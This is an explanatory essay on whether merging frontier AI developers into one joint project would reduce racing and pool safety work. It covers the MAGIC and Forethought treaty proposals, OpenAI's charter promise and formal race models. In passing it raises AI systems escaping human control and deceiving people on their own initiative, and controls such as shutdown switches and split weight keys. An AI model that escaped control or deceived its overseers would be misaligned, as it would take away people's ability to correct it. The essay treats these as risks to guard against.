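# Would a joint frontier AI project reduce racing and pool safety work?

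## The argument for a joint frontier project and what it assumes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A joint frontier project would be a single organization, owned by several states or formed by several developers, that develops its members' most advanced AI in place of their separate efforts. Nobody has set one up. Researchers have proposed several, mostly because they worry that companies and countries competing to build the strongest system will neglect its dangers. Supporters expect a merged project to move more carefully than competitors can. Critics doubt that a merger would end the competition, and some fear how much power it would give a few people.

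A system such as ChatGPT or Claude is built on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant that can write, program or carry out tasks on a computer. Much of the cost is for computing power, or "compute", which includes the chips and their electricity. Few organizations can pay for the largest runs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) referred to a handful of American companies. The best-known developers are still American or American-owned (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. New laboratories also keep appearing. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 founded over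 two years, with $23 billion between them.

Many of these organizations say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any economically useful task that people do, and then toward superintelligence, which would surpass people across a broad range of tasks. Proposals for a merger mostly concern this final stage of development. Ordinary AI products, such as software that reads medical scans, would stay outside the merger.

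### Who would merge with whom

In a company merger, two or more developers put their staff, chips and models under one board. Governments own no share of the merged company, antitrust law is an obstacle, and every developer that does not join remains a competitor.

A national project brings a country's developers into a single program that its government runs or closely supervises. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines a similar arrangement in which the whole West has one project, closely tied to the US government. China would remain outside and would probably have its own project.

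A project of allies has several friendly governments as owners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a project, which the United States and eight partners would found and China could join later.

The most ambitious type of joint project includes rivals from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that the United States and China might champion MAGIC together, with membership open to all countries and a worldwide ban on advanced AI development elsewhere. The ban matters to the definition because a joint project whose members kept their own frontier programs would be one more competitor. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly described something similar to his staff as one of three possible endgames for superintelligence. According to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company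 dominating all rivals*, which relays The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, in this scenario the main laboratories would merge, or route their research through a single international consortium that supplies models to the participating nations.

Altman himself reportedly preferred another of the three, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would check developers without merging them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also wants coordination without a merger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to admit outside evaluators and agree on limits to the pace of progress. Advocates of a joint project therefore have to show what a merger would add to inspection and agreed limits.

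### Six terms

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or take more risk because a rival may get there first. For example, a newspaper editor may be tempted to skip a final call to check the facts if the delay could let a rival publish the story first. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said competition between AI developers could make it harder for them to put safety first.

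Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. It is easy to satisfy an instruction in the wrong way. For example, a cleaner paid a bonus for every empty bin can earn it by tipping the rubbish behind the shed. Training has the same problem because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Developers cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and although testing can reveal failures, it can't prove that none remain.

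The alignment tax is the extra time and money, or the lost performance, that comes with building an AI system safely. Hausenloy and colleagues call it a "safety tax" and give the examples of direct internet access and more computing power. Both make a system more capable and easier to sell, so a developer that holds back on either loses ground to one that does not.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which developers or regulators judge that a system needs stronger safeguards before work continues. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide thresholds, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. No developer would cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

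A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training, internal use or release for the sake of safety. For example, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of the model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human work. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry, and that it could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control the results.

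In these terms, the case for merging rests on four claims. A merger could bear out one claim but not another. MAGIC and Forethought's draft treaty test all four together, because designing a whole institution requires deciding who joins, who may halt the work and who shares in the results.

### No rival left to punish caution

Suppose that two companies each have a new model ready, and each could spend three more months testing it. If only one tests, it loses customers to the other, and with them some of the money for its next training run. Expecting this, both release early, although each would prefer that both test. A merged project that tested for three months would earn its revenue three months later, but no rival would overtake it. *Taking control* (2023) defends MAGIC on this ground, as a way to study advanced AI without a race between corporations.

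A formal model of an AI race tests whether merging teams reduces the risks they take, and under what conditions. The argument for a joint project assumes that companies with rivals cannot be very cautious, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a test of that assumption.

This reasoning applies only to developers inside the merger. A state or developer outside it that can still build frontier AI could pull ahead if the joint project slows down for safety, just as a member could have before the merger. So the claim assumes that capable non-members are few, and preferably far behind. Whether that assumption is safe depends on the type of merger. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged tomorrow, they would still compete with Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers. A single Western project would leave mainly China outside, so the question there is how much racing would continue with one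 strong rival.

On paper, a project that includes every serious rival has no outside competitor. But it depends on members being able to detect secret frontier development by a party that has agreed not to do it. Even if nobody cheats, a government that can't check on its partners may start a secret program of its own as insurance, so suspicion alone could bring race pressure back. Hausenloy and colleagues would monitor compute, because large training runs need many chips, which are hard to hide. They concede that monitoring gets harder as better algorithms let developers build strong models with fewer chips.

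In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues describe a slowdown without a merger of developers. Superintelligence is delayed until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. They use the scenario to test whether detecting covert programs could sustain a slowdown among separate developers.

The argument also assumes that competition, on balance, discourages caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he also describes a "Race to the Top". He writes that recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this effect is large, a merger would remove an incentive to be careful as well as an incentive to rush. Nuclear power and airlines offer a test of whether less competition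 means more safety, because competition in both industries has varied over time.

### Room to slow down near dangerous thresholds

Supporters of a joint project think the danger is greatest in the period when AI systems take over building their successors. Even a careful developer might be unable to stop then. In Forethought's 2026 note, the author asks for "breathing space" during that period and thinks that even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

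A joint project's lead limits how long it can pause. A merged project nine months ahead of the nearest non-member can stop for a total of nine months before the other catches up, while one three weeks ahead can hardly stop at all. Merging lengthens the lead by putting the members' chips behind one effort, and Forethought's proposal would lengthen it further by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That would bring AGI sooner. The proposal trades earlier AGI for more control over when development stops and starts, so the project would speed up early in order to slow down later. This is a bad trade for anyone who thinks the main need is more years before AGI arrives.

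A lead helps only if leaders are willing to use it to slow down, and the claim assumes that delay has few drawbacks for them. But idle data centers could lose money, ministers may worry about the next election, and patients could wait longer for medicines that a stronger system might have helped to find. A state that feared a covert program would also see every month of delay as dangerous in itself.

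The leaders also need a good way to use the time. Amodei recalls in his September essay that calls for a pause in 2023 faced this question, and he thinks they made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, though he still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. The claim depends on leaders sharing a judgment like this and still holding to it when they reach the threshold and the next training run is ready to start.

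The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, is a test of whether the people in charge of a joint project stop when their original reason for hurrying no longer applies. NASA's Space Shuttle is a test of whether delay does little harm to an organization once it has no domestic rival.

### Scarce researchers and chips in one place

Relatively few people know how to do alignment research on the most advanced models, and they work for competing companies. A team at one company may spend months on a problem that another has already solved and kept confidential. Researchers outside the companies often have to work on weaker models, whose faults may differ from those of the strongest. Each company also divides its chips between safety experiments and training its next product.

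In a merged project, safety researchers would study the same models and could see each other's results, including failed experiments. *Taking control* describes MAGIC as the world's unified safety project, which would hire talented people from many countries to work on controlling highly capable systems. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its exclusive resources to attract them.

This claim assumes that safety work benefits from being concentrated in one project. Research does not always benefit from concentration, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of approaches and groups would likely make faster progress. As a compromise, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make security and control harder. Pooling alignment research would test how much concentration adds beyond what separate groups could achieve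 by publishing their results and sharing access to models.

The argument also assumes that a merger speeds up safety work more than capabilities. The pooled chips can train stronger models as well as run safety experiments, and many of the people can do both kinds of work. As a hypothetical example, if a dangerous threshold is twelve months away and alignment researchers finish one unit of work a month, they will finish twelve units before then. If a merger doubles the speed of alignment work but triples the speed of capabilities, the project will reach the threshold in four months with only eight units done. It would then have to pause capabilities work for two months to finish the same twelve units.

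A single result can sometimes advance both safety and capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that methods for getting the same ability from smaller, more understandable models could make the largest models far more capable if a developer applied them there. They want MAGIC, the joint project they propose, to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, is a test of whether pooling speeds up capabilities.

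### A stake for rival states

If a government learned that a rival was months away from a system that would give the rival a decisive military or economic lead, it could speed up its own program and drop some of the checks. It could also try to steal the rival's model weights, or launch a preventive attack (sabotage or a military strike) to stop the rival from gaining that lead. Forethought's 2026 note mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centers among the threats that some countries could make if the United States built AGI alone.

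A share in the project would give that government a reason not to attack it. If the government owned part of the data center, had a vote on how members use the system and expected a portion of the returns, an attack would destroy something of its own. Hausenloy and colleagues stress that a share would appeal to states that would otherwise have no say. Forethought proposes extending some benefits to non-members that agree to stop training frontier models, so that they too would have something to lose by stealing weights or racing.

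For this to work, members have to trust that their stake will be honored, which is harder to achieve than granting the stake. Whoever controls the system when the profits arrive would have to pay out the shares, and a country that alone controls a superintelligence might have little reason to do so. Its partners might have no way to force it. Forethought's draft therefore includes physical guarantees, among them switches that let the leaders of every founding member shut down the data centers.

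Guarantees of this kind conflict with secrecy. More access lets each member check on the others better, but it also gives each member more chances to copy the weights and leave. Hausenloy and colleagues would resolve the conflict by letting many states take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research. A state that joined only the ban would then have to trust the others' account of how far the research had gone, which might not reassure a government that had been considering a preventive attack. The 1946 American proposal to place the world's atomic plants under international ownership is a test of whether rival states will trust a shared stake and whether it removes their reasons to attack.

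## MAGIC and the Forethought treaty draft: two proposals for a single project

Proposals on this scale tend to be general, but two are detailed enough to show how their parts should fit together. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a worldwide project, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in October 2023. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a project of allies in a Forethought note published on 26 January 2026. He also circulated the note in a newsletter as *An international project to develop AGI* and on a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*.

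### How MAGIC would end the race

Some other proposals would have auditors examine a model after a company has trained it. In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this is too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities during training. They point out that governments restrict biological weapons without waiting for somebody to make one. They want supervisors who can watch a training run from the start and abort it, and they conclude that this requires one central facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else.

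Member governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies, which rent chips to almost every AI developer, to refuse any training run above a set size. These companies already track how much computing their customers use, so governments would need no new monitoring at home, but they would have to verify one another's enforcement. In the longer run, members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell these chips, or the equipment for making them, to states that did not join or broke the rules.

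Researchers in the facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. They would try to match that ability with designs that people can understand and whose limits they know. If they could prove such a model safe, they would move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

The facility's security would protect the ban, because a state that stole a model would no longer need to train its own. It would have no internet connection, its scientists would work in separate groups, and those who left could not join similar projects. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because of its strong relations with both the United States and China.

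Shared benefits give states a reason to accept the ban. MAGIC's first products would be narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as curing cancer. Sharing a discovery with another country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. General-purpose systems, which would be much more profitable, would come later and only if MAGIC judged them safe enough.

Only the ban removes competition. Without it, MAGIC's directors would feel the same race pressure as any company's. If the United States, China and fifty other states passed the ban but never opened the facility, racing would still stop, at least among those who obeyed. In *Taking control*, Miotti credits the limit on computing power with letting MAGIC do its research without a race. The facility adds research on controlling advanced systems, and a prospect of rewards that may encourage members to keep complying with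 the ban.

Miotti also wants governments to be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model in an emergency, and to practice doing so. In one drill he imagines, officials would contact OpenAI and have it take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. He suggests that a single country could start this without a merged project, along with a national limit on training runs.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans first and then building a treaty on them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of such a treaty, with provisions adapted from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The case for MAGIC therefore depends on the major powers obeying the ban, which would leave the project without rivals, but Hausenloy and colleagues give little reason to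 expect those powers to sign.

### MacAskill's project of allies

MacAskill prioritizes feasibility and models his proposal on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to own a global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar argue that AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes, which makes the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN less suitable as models.

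The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15 percent among them. Other states and investors could buy 23 percent, and countries that obeyed the limits on training would share the remaining 10 percent.

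In the Forethought note, MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives. He expects it to constrain any one country's power more than a project run by the US government alone, and perhaps to have a longer lead because allies would add their resources. But it would be more bureaucratic, which could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system, and more participants would make secrets harder to keep. Compared with regulated private companies, an international project's main advantage is a better chance of monopoly, with less racing and more time to deal with misalignment. However, it could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

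In that last comparison, China is a possible cause of racing or conflict. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes Washington would not accept it. His preferred project could therefore end the race among American companies and still face a Chinese competitor. Forethought examines this problem separately for a single Western project.

Like Hausenloy and colleagues, MacAskill relies on exclusivity. He attributes most of the gains to a monopoly on building AGI, whether in law or only in practice, and to preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. He wants the monopoly to last through the final stage because he expects far more safety work once AI systems can do research themselves, so a month of delay after that point would be worth more than a month before it.

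He calls the note work in progress, does not plan to pursue that line of research, and thinks only "tentatively" that such a project is feasible and desirable. He is more confident that somebody should work out the best version in advance, in case a sudden event makes governments want one. He also thinks American leaders are more likely to regard AI as comparable to electricity than to expect it to improve itself explosively, and leaders who see it as comparable to electricity have less reason to join.

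MacAskill weakens the recommendation further in a footnote in the Forethought newsletter. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that a burst of self-improvement driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. A milder burst would make a pause in that period less urgent. There would also be less reason to end competition if companies had to solve alignment to sell their products.

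### Who may still build, and what happens at the line

Both proposals measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti describes that as around the size of ChatGPT, so it would have held commercial AI near its 2023 level. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Either project could change its limit as better algorithms got more ability out of the same computation.

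Under MAGIC, nobody else may go above the line. *Taking control* adds a lower line, above which a company must give a regulator positive evidence that its system is safe. For example, it must show that the system will not deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti acknowledges that experts do not know how to produce such evidence. Until someone finds a way, the lower line would also work much like a ban. Companies could build what they liked below it.

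The Forethought draft is looser. A member may train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and overseers check that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A drug company could perhaps get permission to train a very large protein model. The treaty text includes this exception, although MacAskill's summary of his design describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project. The effect of the exception would depend heavily on who grants it.

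As drafted, the treaty might let the United States control training runs alone, because its 52 percent of the votes is enough to win an ordinary vote. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary, the consent of two thirds of the founders. His list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds AGI, releasing a model and setting limits on the values that the model learns. It does not include approving an outside training run, or starting or stopping one of the project's own. An American government under pressure from its own companies could therefore approve runs that its partners thought reckless.

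The two projects would also behave differently once their own systems reached a dangerous level. MAGIC would have to stop scaling unless it had proof of safety. MacAskill's treaty requires extensive testing to minimize the risk of losing control, and a "responsible scaling policy" approved by two thirds of the votes. AI companies already have such policies, which set out the safeguards they will add as tests reveal more dangerous abilities.

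Miotti rejects such policies in *Taking control*. He argues that a system counts as safe under them until testers show otherwise, that nobody has a complete list of the abilities to test for, and that a company may break its own policy if it thinks a competitor is taking unacceptable risks. A monopoly would weaken the third objection, because it would have no competitor to use as a justification unless China were still outside the project. The first two objections apply to MacAskill's project as much as to a company.

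MacAskill's treaty includes physical ways to stop the United States from taking over. Every founder would have shutdown switches, and half the data centers would be outside American territory. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing, so that any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights but no fewer could. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the shutdown switches, so he offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, which would slow a reckless majority but not stop it.

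### A system too dangerous for anyone

If a system is too dangerous for a company to build, it is hard to see why a consortium should be allowed to build it. A model that escapes human control is no safer if several governments own it. Miotti's complaint that safeguards for such systems do not exist also applies to MAGIC, however carefully its scientists work. The consortium would also bring together the best researchers and the most chips, which an attempt at superintelligence would need.

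Some people conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is written for governments that want to prevent it. OpenAI wants to keep building stronger systems, but it warns in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, a consortium that solved alignment would still have to decide how capable to make its systems.

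Supporters of MAGIC can answer that the consortium is allowed, but not required, to build such a system. A company loses ground if it waits for proof while its rivals keep training, whereas MAGIC could wait for years. This is a good answer, but it depends on who decides when the proof is sufficient. Miotti leaves that decision jointly to MAGIC's researchers and world leaders. Both would have reasons to go ahead, since the researchers would have devoted their careers to the project and the leaders would have promised their voters its benefits.

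Another reply is that the same system is less dangerous in some hands than in others. Part of the danger at a company comes from rushed testing, theft and early release, and an isolated laboratory with no launch date would reduce all three. Similarly, we let high-security laboratories keep viruses that we would not let a school keep. But people know how viruses spread and can design laboratories to contain them. Nobody knows this much about a system that might outthink the people containing it, so the comparison holds best for models not much stronger than today's.

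The remaining reply is that a ban with no laboratory might not last. States would have to give up the technology indefinitely and get nothing in return, so some would start covert programs. MAGIC offers them medicines early and perhaps more later. If safety researchers also need strong models to learn how to control them, an isolated facility may be the least bad place to build those models. Opponents can accept much of this and still ask MAGIC to stop at the narrow scientific systems that Hausenloy and colleagues want to build first.

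The objection is harder for MacAskill to answer. His project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and he accepts that its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. He compares it with three alternatives, and somebody builds AGI in all of them. His comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the project to a worldwide ban, if one were achievable.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

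OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a much smaller version of the idea. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

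If OpenAI stepped aside for another project, this would reduce racing by removing one competitor at the most dangerous moment, with no treaty or ban. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project was careful enough and close enough. Google and the Chinese companies would also still be racing if OpenAI stepped aside for Anthropic.

The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. It gained some official backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new corporation to adopt the charter as its guiding principles. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, notes in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the promise is missing from the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and argues that it therefore does not legally bind the company.

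OpenAI's newer statements point away from its promise to step aside. According to Euronews (2026), the five principles Altman published in April 2026 no longer include it. In a weaker passage quoted in The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, the company expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said those five principles guide its work. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that the old promise still holds and to explain how it would carry it out. OpenAI's statement of 30 November does not mention the promise and calls for shared safety standards among many companies that continue to compete.

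## A formal model of an AI race: what merging teams changes

MAGIC and MacAskill's project both depend on the idea that developers take fewer risks when they have fewer rivals. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) turns this idea into a small mathematical model, which later authors have extended. The model lets us calculate how much a merger improves safety, and how much of that improvement is lost if a single competitor stays outside.

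### How the race works

Several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

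For example, suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.1. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and scores 0.2. The weaker team wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

μ determines how much of a gap in capability a team can make up for by dropping precautions. If μ is 1, dropping all of them makes up for the widest possible gap. If μ is 10, it makes up for only a tenth of that gap, so teams have much less reason to take risks.

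A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. Each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### Why teams cut safety

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to reality in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then face the same decision and choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning.

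Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, so it now beats the strongest rival whenever it would have finished less than ε behind. Capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to μ, so this happens in a share ε/μ of races, however many rivals there are. In those races the team gets its own AI, worth s on average, instead of a rival's, worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains ε × se/μ.

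But the team also takes more risk in the races that it would have won anyway. These are one in n, and in each of them the chance of success falls by ε, so the team loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne).

If this is more than 1, teams choose 1, which is complete safety. This matches the paper, which gives the chance of disaster as 1 − μ/(ne), or 0 when μ is at least ne.

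The number of teams changes only the loss a team expects from taking extra risk, not the gain from overtaking a rival. A team's extra risk affects it only if it wins. One of two teams wins half the time, so it bears half of any extra risk it takes, whereas one of twenty will probably lose and so seldom bears the extra risk.

Armstrong and colleagues consider only tiny changes in safety, so a large one is worth checking. Suppose μ and e are both 1 and five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2. If one team drops to 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 30 percent, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls from 4 to 3 percent, so it has no reason to drop.

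### What one outsider costs

With μ and e both at 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If four of them merge and the fifth stays out, two teams remain and each chooses 0.5. If the fifth also joins, the formula no longer applies. The single remaining team wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by cutting safety and chooses 1.

So if all teams but one merge, the chance of disaster is still 50 percent, because five partners or fifty would choose a safety level of 0.5 with one competitor outside. Going from five teams to four raises safety only to 0.25, and going from four to three raises it to 0.33. The last merger, from two teams to one, adds more safety than the previous three combined. In the model, MacAskill's project of allies would therefore get less than half of the available safety gain if China stayed outside as a serious competitor,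 even though it would have done most of the merging.

The other way to make the race safer is to lower enmity. Five separate teams with an enmity of 0.2 all choose complete safety without merging, because ne is then 1, and two teams do so at an enmity of 0.5. After a partial merger, the outsider therefore needs a smaller share of the benefits before it stops cutting corners.

An enmity of 0.2 would require the companies to split the prize almost equally, which they might find as hard to agree on as a merger. Suppose five companies are racing for a prize of $105 billion and value a disaster at $0. If the winner has promised $20 billion to each of the others, it keeps $25 billion. Losing then costs a company $5 billion out of $25 billion, so e is 0.2. By the same calculation, the tenth of the returns that MacAskill reserves for all the countries that obey the training limits would lower an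 outsider's enmity by at most 0.1, from 1 to 0.9.

Fear of disaster can also lower enmity. Suppose the winner keeps a $100 billion prize without sharing any of it, but each company would count a disaster as a $400 billion loss. Winning is then $100 billion better than losing and $500 billion better than a disaster, so e is again 0.2. People who expect an AI disaster to kill them may therefore have fairly low enmity toward their commercial rivals, while a government that expects a rival's victory to destroy its country may have very high enmity.

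*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by AI companies to share extreme profits. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing both enmity and the number of teams. They suggest building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity, and they think encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number.

### When teams know how strong they are

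In the first version of the model, no team knows its own capability. In a second version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', and chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they would rarely win without it, and so would rarely bear its consequences.

In a third version, everybody knows everything, and only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to choose s − Δ to draw level. Doing so is worthwhile only if winning at that level, which is worth s − Δ, is better than letting the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety as high as s = Δ/e without tempting the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety of up to 0.3.

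The table gives the chance of disaster with μ at 1, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| Two | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| One | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, and that ignorance is the safest condition throughout their model. They admit, however, that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other.

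The third row matters most for our question. Sharing the gains among five teams removes all the risk when they are ignorant, but leaves more than a third of it when they know how they compare. A complete merger removes all the risk in every column. The model therefore supports sharing gains as a substitute for merging only if developers are ignorant, and they probably aren't, since AI companies test each other's models and publish scores.

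In the model, merging teams can also raise the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3 percent with two teams and just over 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The effect appears where the risk is already low, and splitting teams up is useful only in very specific situations, according to the paper.

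### What the model leaves out

A team with no rivals chooses complete safety because the model includes no penalty for delay. The Manhattan Project and the Space Shuttle help show whether real projects without a rival treat delay as harmless. The model also assumes that any team can reach complete safety by going slowly enough. Miotti in effect denies this by complaining that nobody knows how to prove an advanced system safe. If the highest achievable safety were 0.6, a perfect merger would still leave a 40 percent chance of disaster.

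The model also gives merged teams no extra capability. Four teams that become one get a single draw between 0 and μ, like any other team, although they would really have four times the chips and staff. This omission can make a merger look less useful than it is. In the version where every team knows all teams' capabilities, with an enmity of 1, pooling that increased a leader's advantage over the outsider from 0.2 to 0.5 would also raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.5. But pooling can also reduce safety, depending on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so that the leader's safety is 0.4. If the two followers merge and reach 0.8, the leader's advantage and safety both fall to 0.1.

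Finally, safety and speed always conflict in the model, because each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. That may be true of a three-month delay for testing, but an AI system that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. MacAskill suspects that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment, which would mean this part of the model is wrong.

### Luck, waiting and capable laggards

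In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a state with a lower score can still win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety a little greatly raises a state's chance of winning. Luck also changes the result about knowledge. Unless the race is highly decisive, it is less risky when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each state knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the recklessness of states that learn they are close.

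In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser can also cause a disaster, so an outsider matters even when the joint project is sure to win. The more the loser's safety counts, the more dangerous the race becomes.

In both models, each team chooses its level of safety only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead has two states repeatedly choose whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The danger of the race depends largely on the state that is behind. If it has little chance of winning, or does not much mind losing, it waits. If it is hostile and nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles on the technology before it understands it. The shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

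The effect of a merger that leaves one rival outside therefore depends on how far behind that rival will be. Pooling chips could put the rival so far behind that it gives up. It could also leave a country that had been level and patient just far enough behind to become desperate. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which some runners will cut a corner only if they are losing but still within reach of the front.

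*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The game had simple rules, so the results are weak evidence about cabinets and company boards, but they count against the idea that recklessness comes only from a taste for risk.

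Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version of the technology while the chance of that version causing a disaster is above about 20 percent. If researchers reduce that chance below about 17 percent, both states use it at every stage, and the overall danger rises. A joint project that shared partial safety results with a non-member could have this effect. Safety research lowers the danger once the technology is safe enough, or if the rivals are so hostile that they would use the dangerous version anyway.

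Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain between the two rivals that needs no merger. The leader shares some of its other discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. This agreement can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

### Are two rivals worse than five?

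Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a single developer is the safest arrangement and two developers are the worst. Adding a third, fourth or fifth makes each developer less reckless. If this is right, merging five companies into two would increase the danger, and only merging the last two into one would help.

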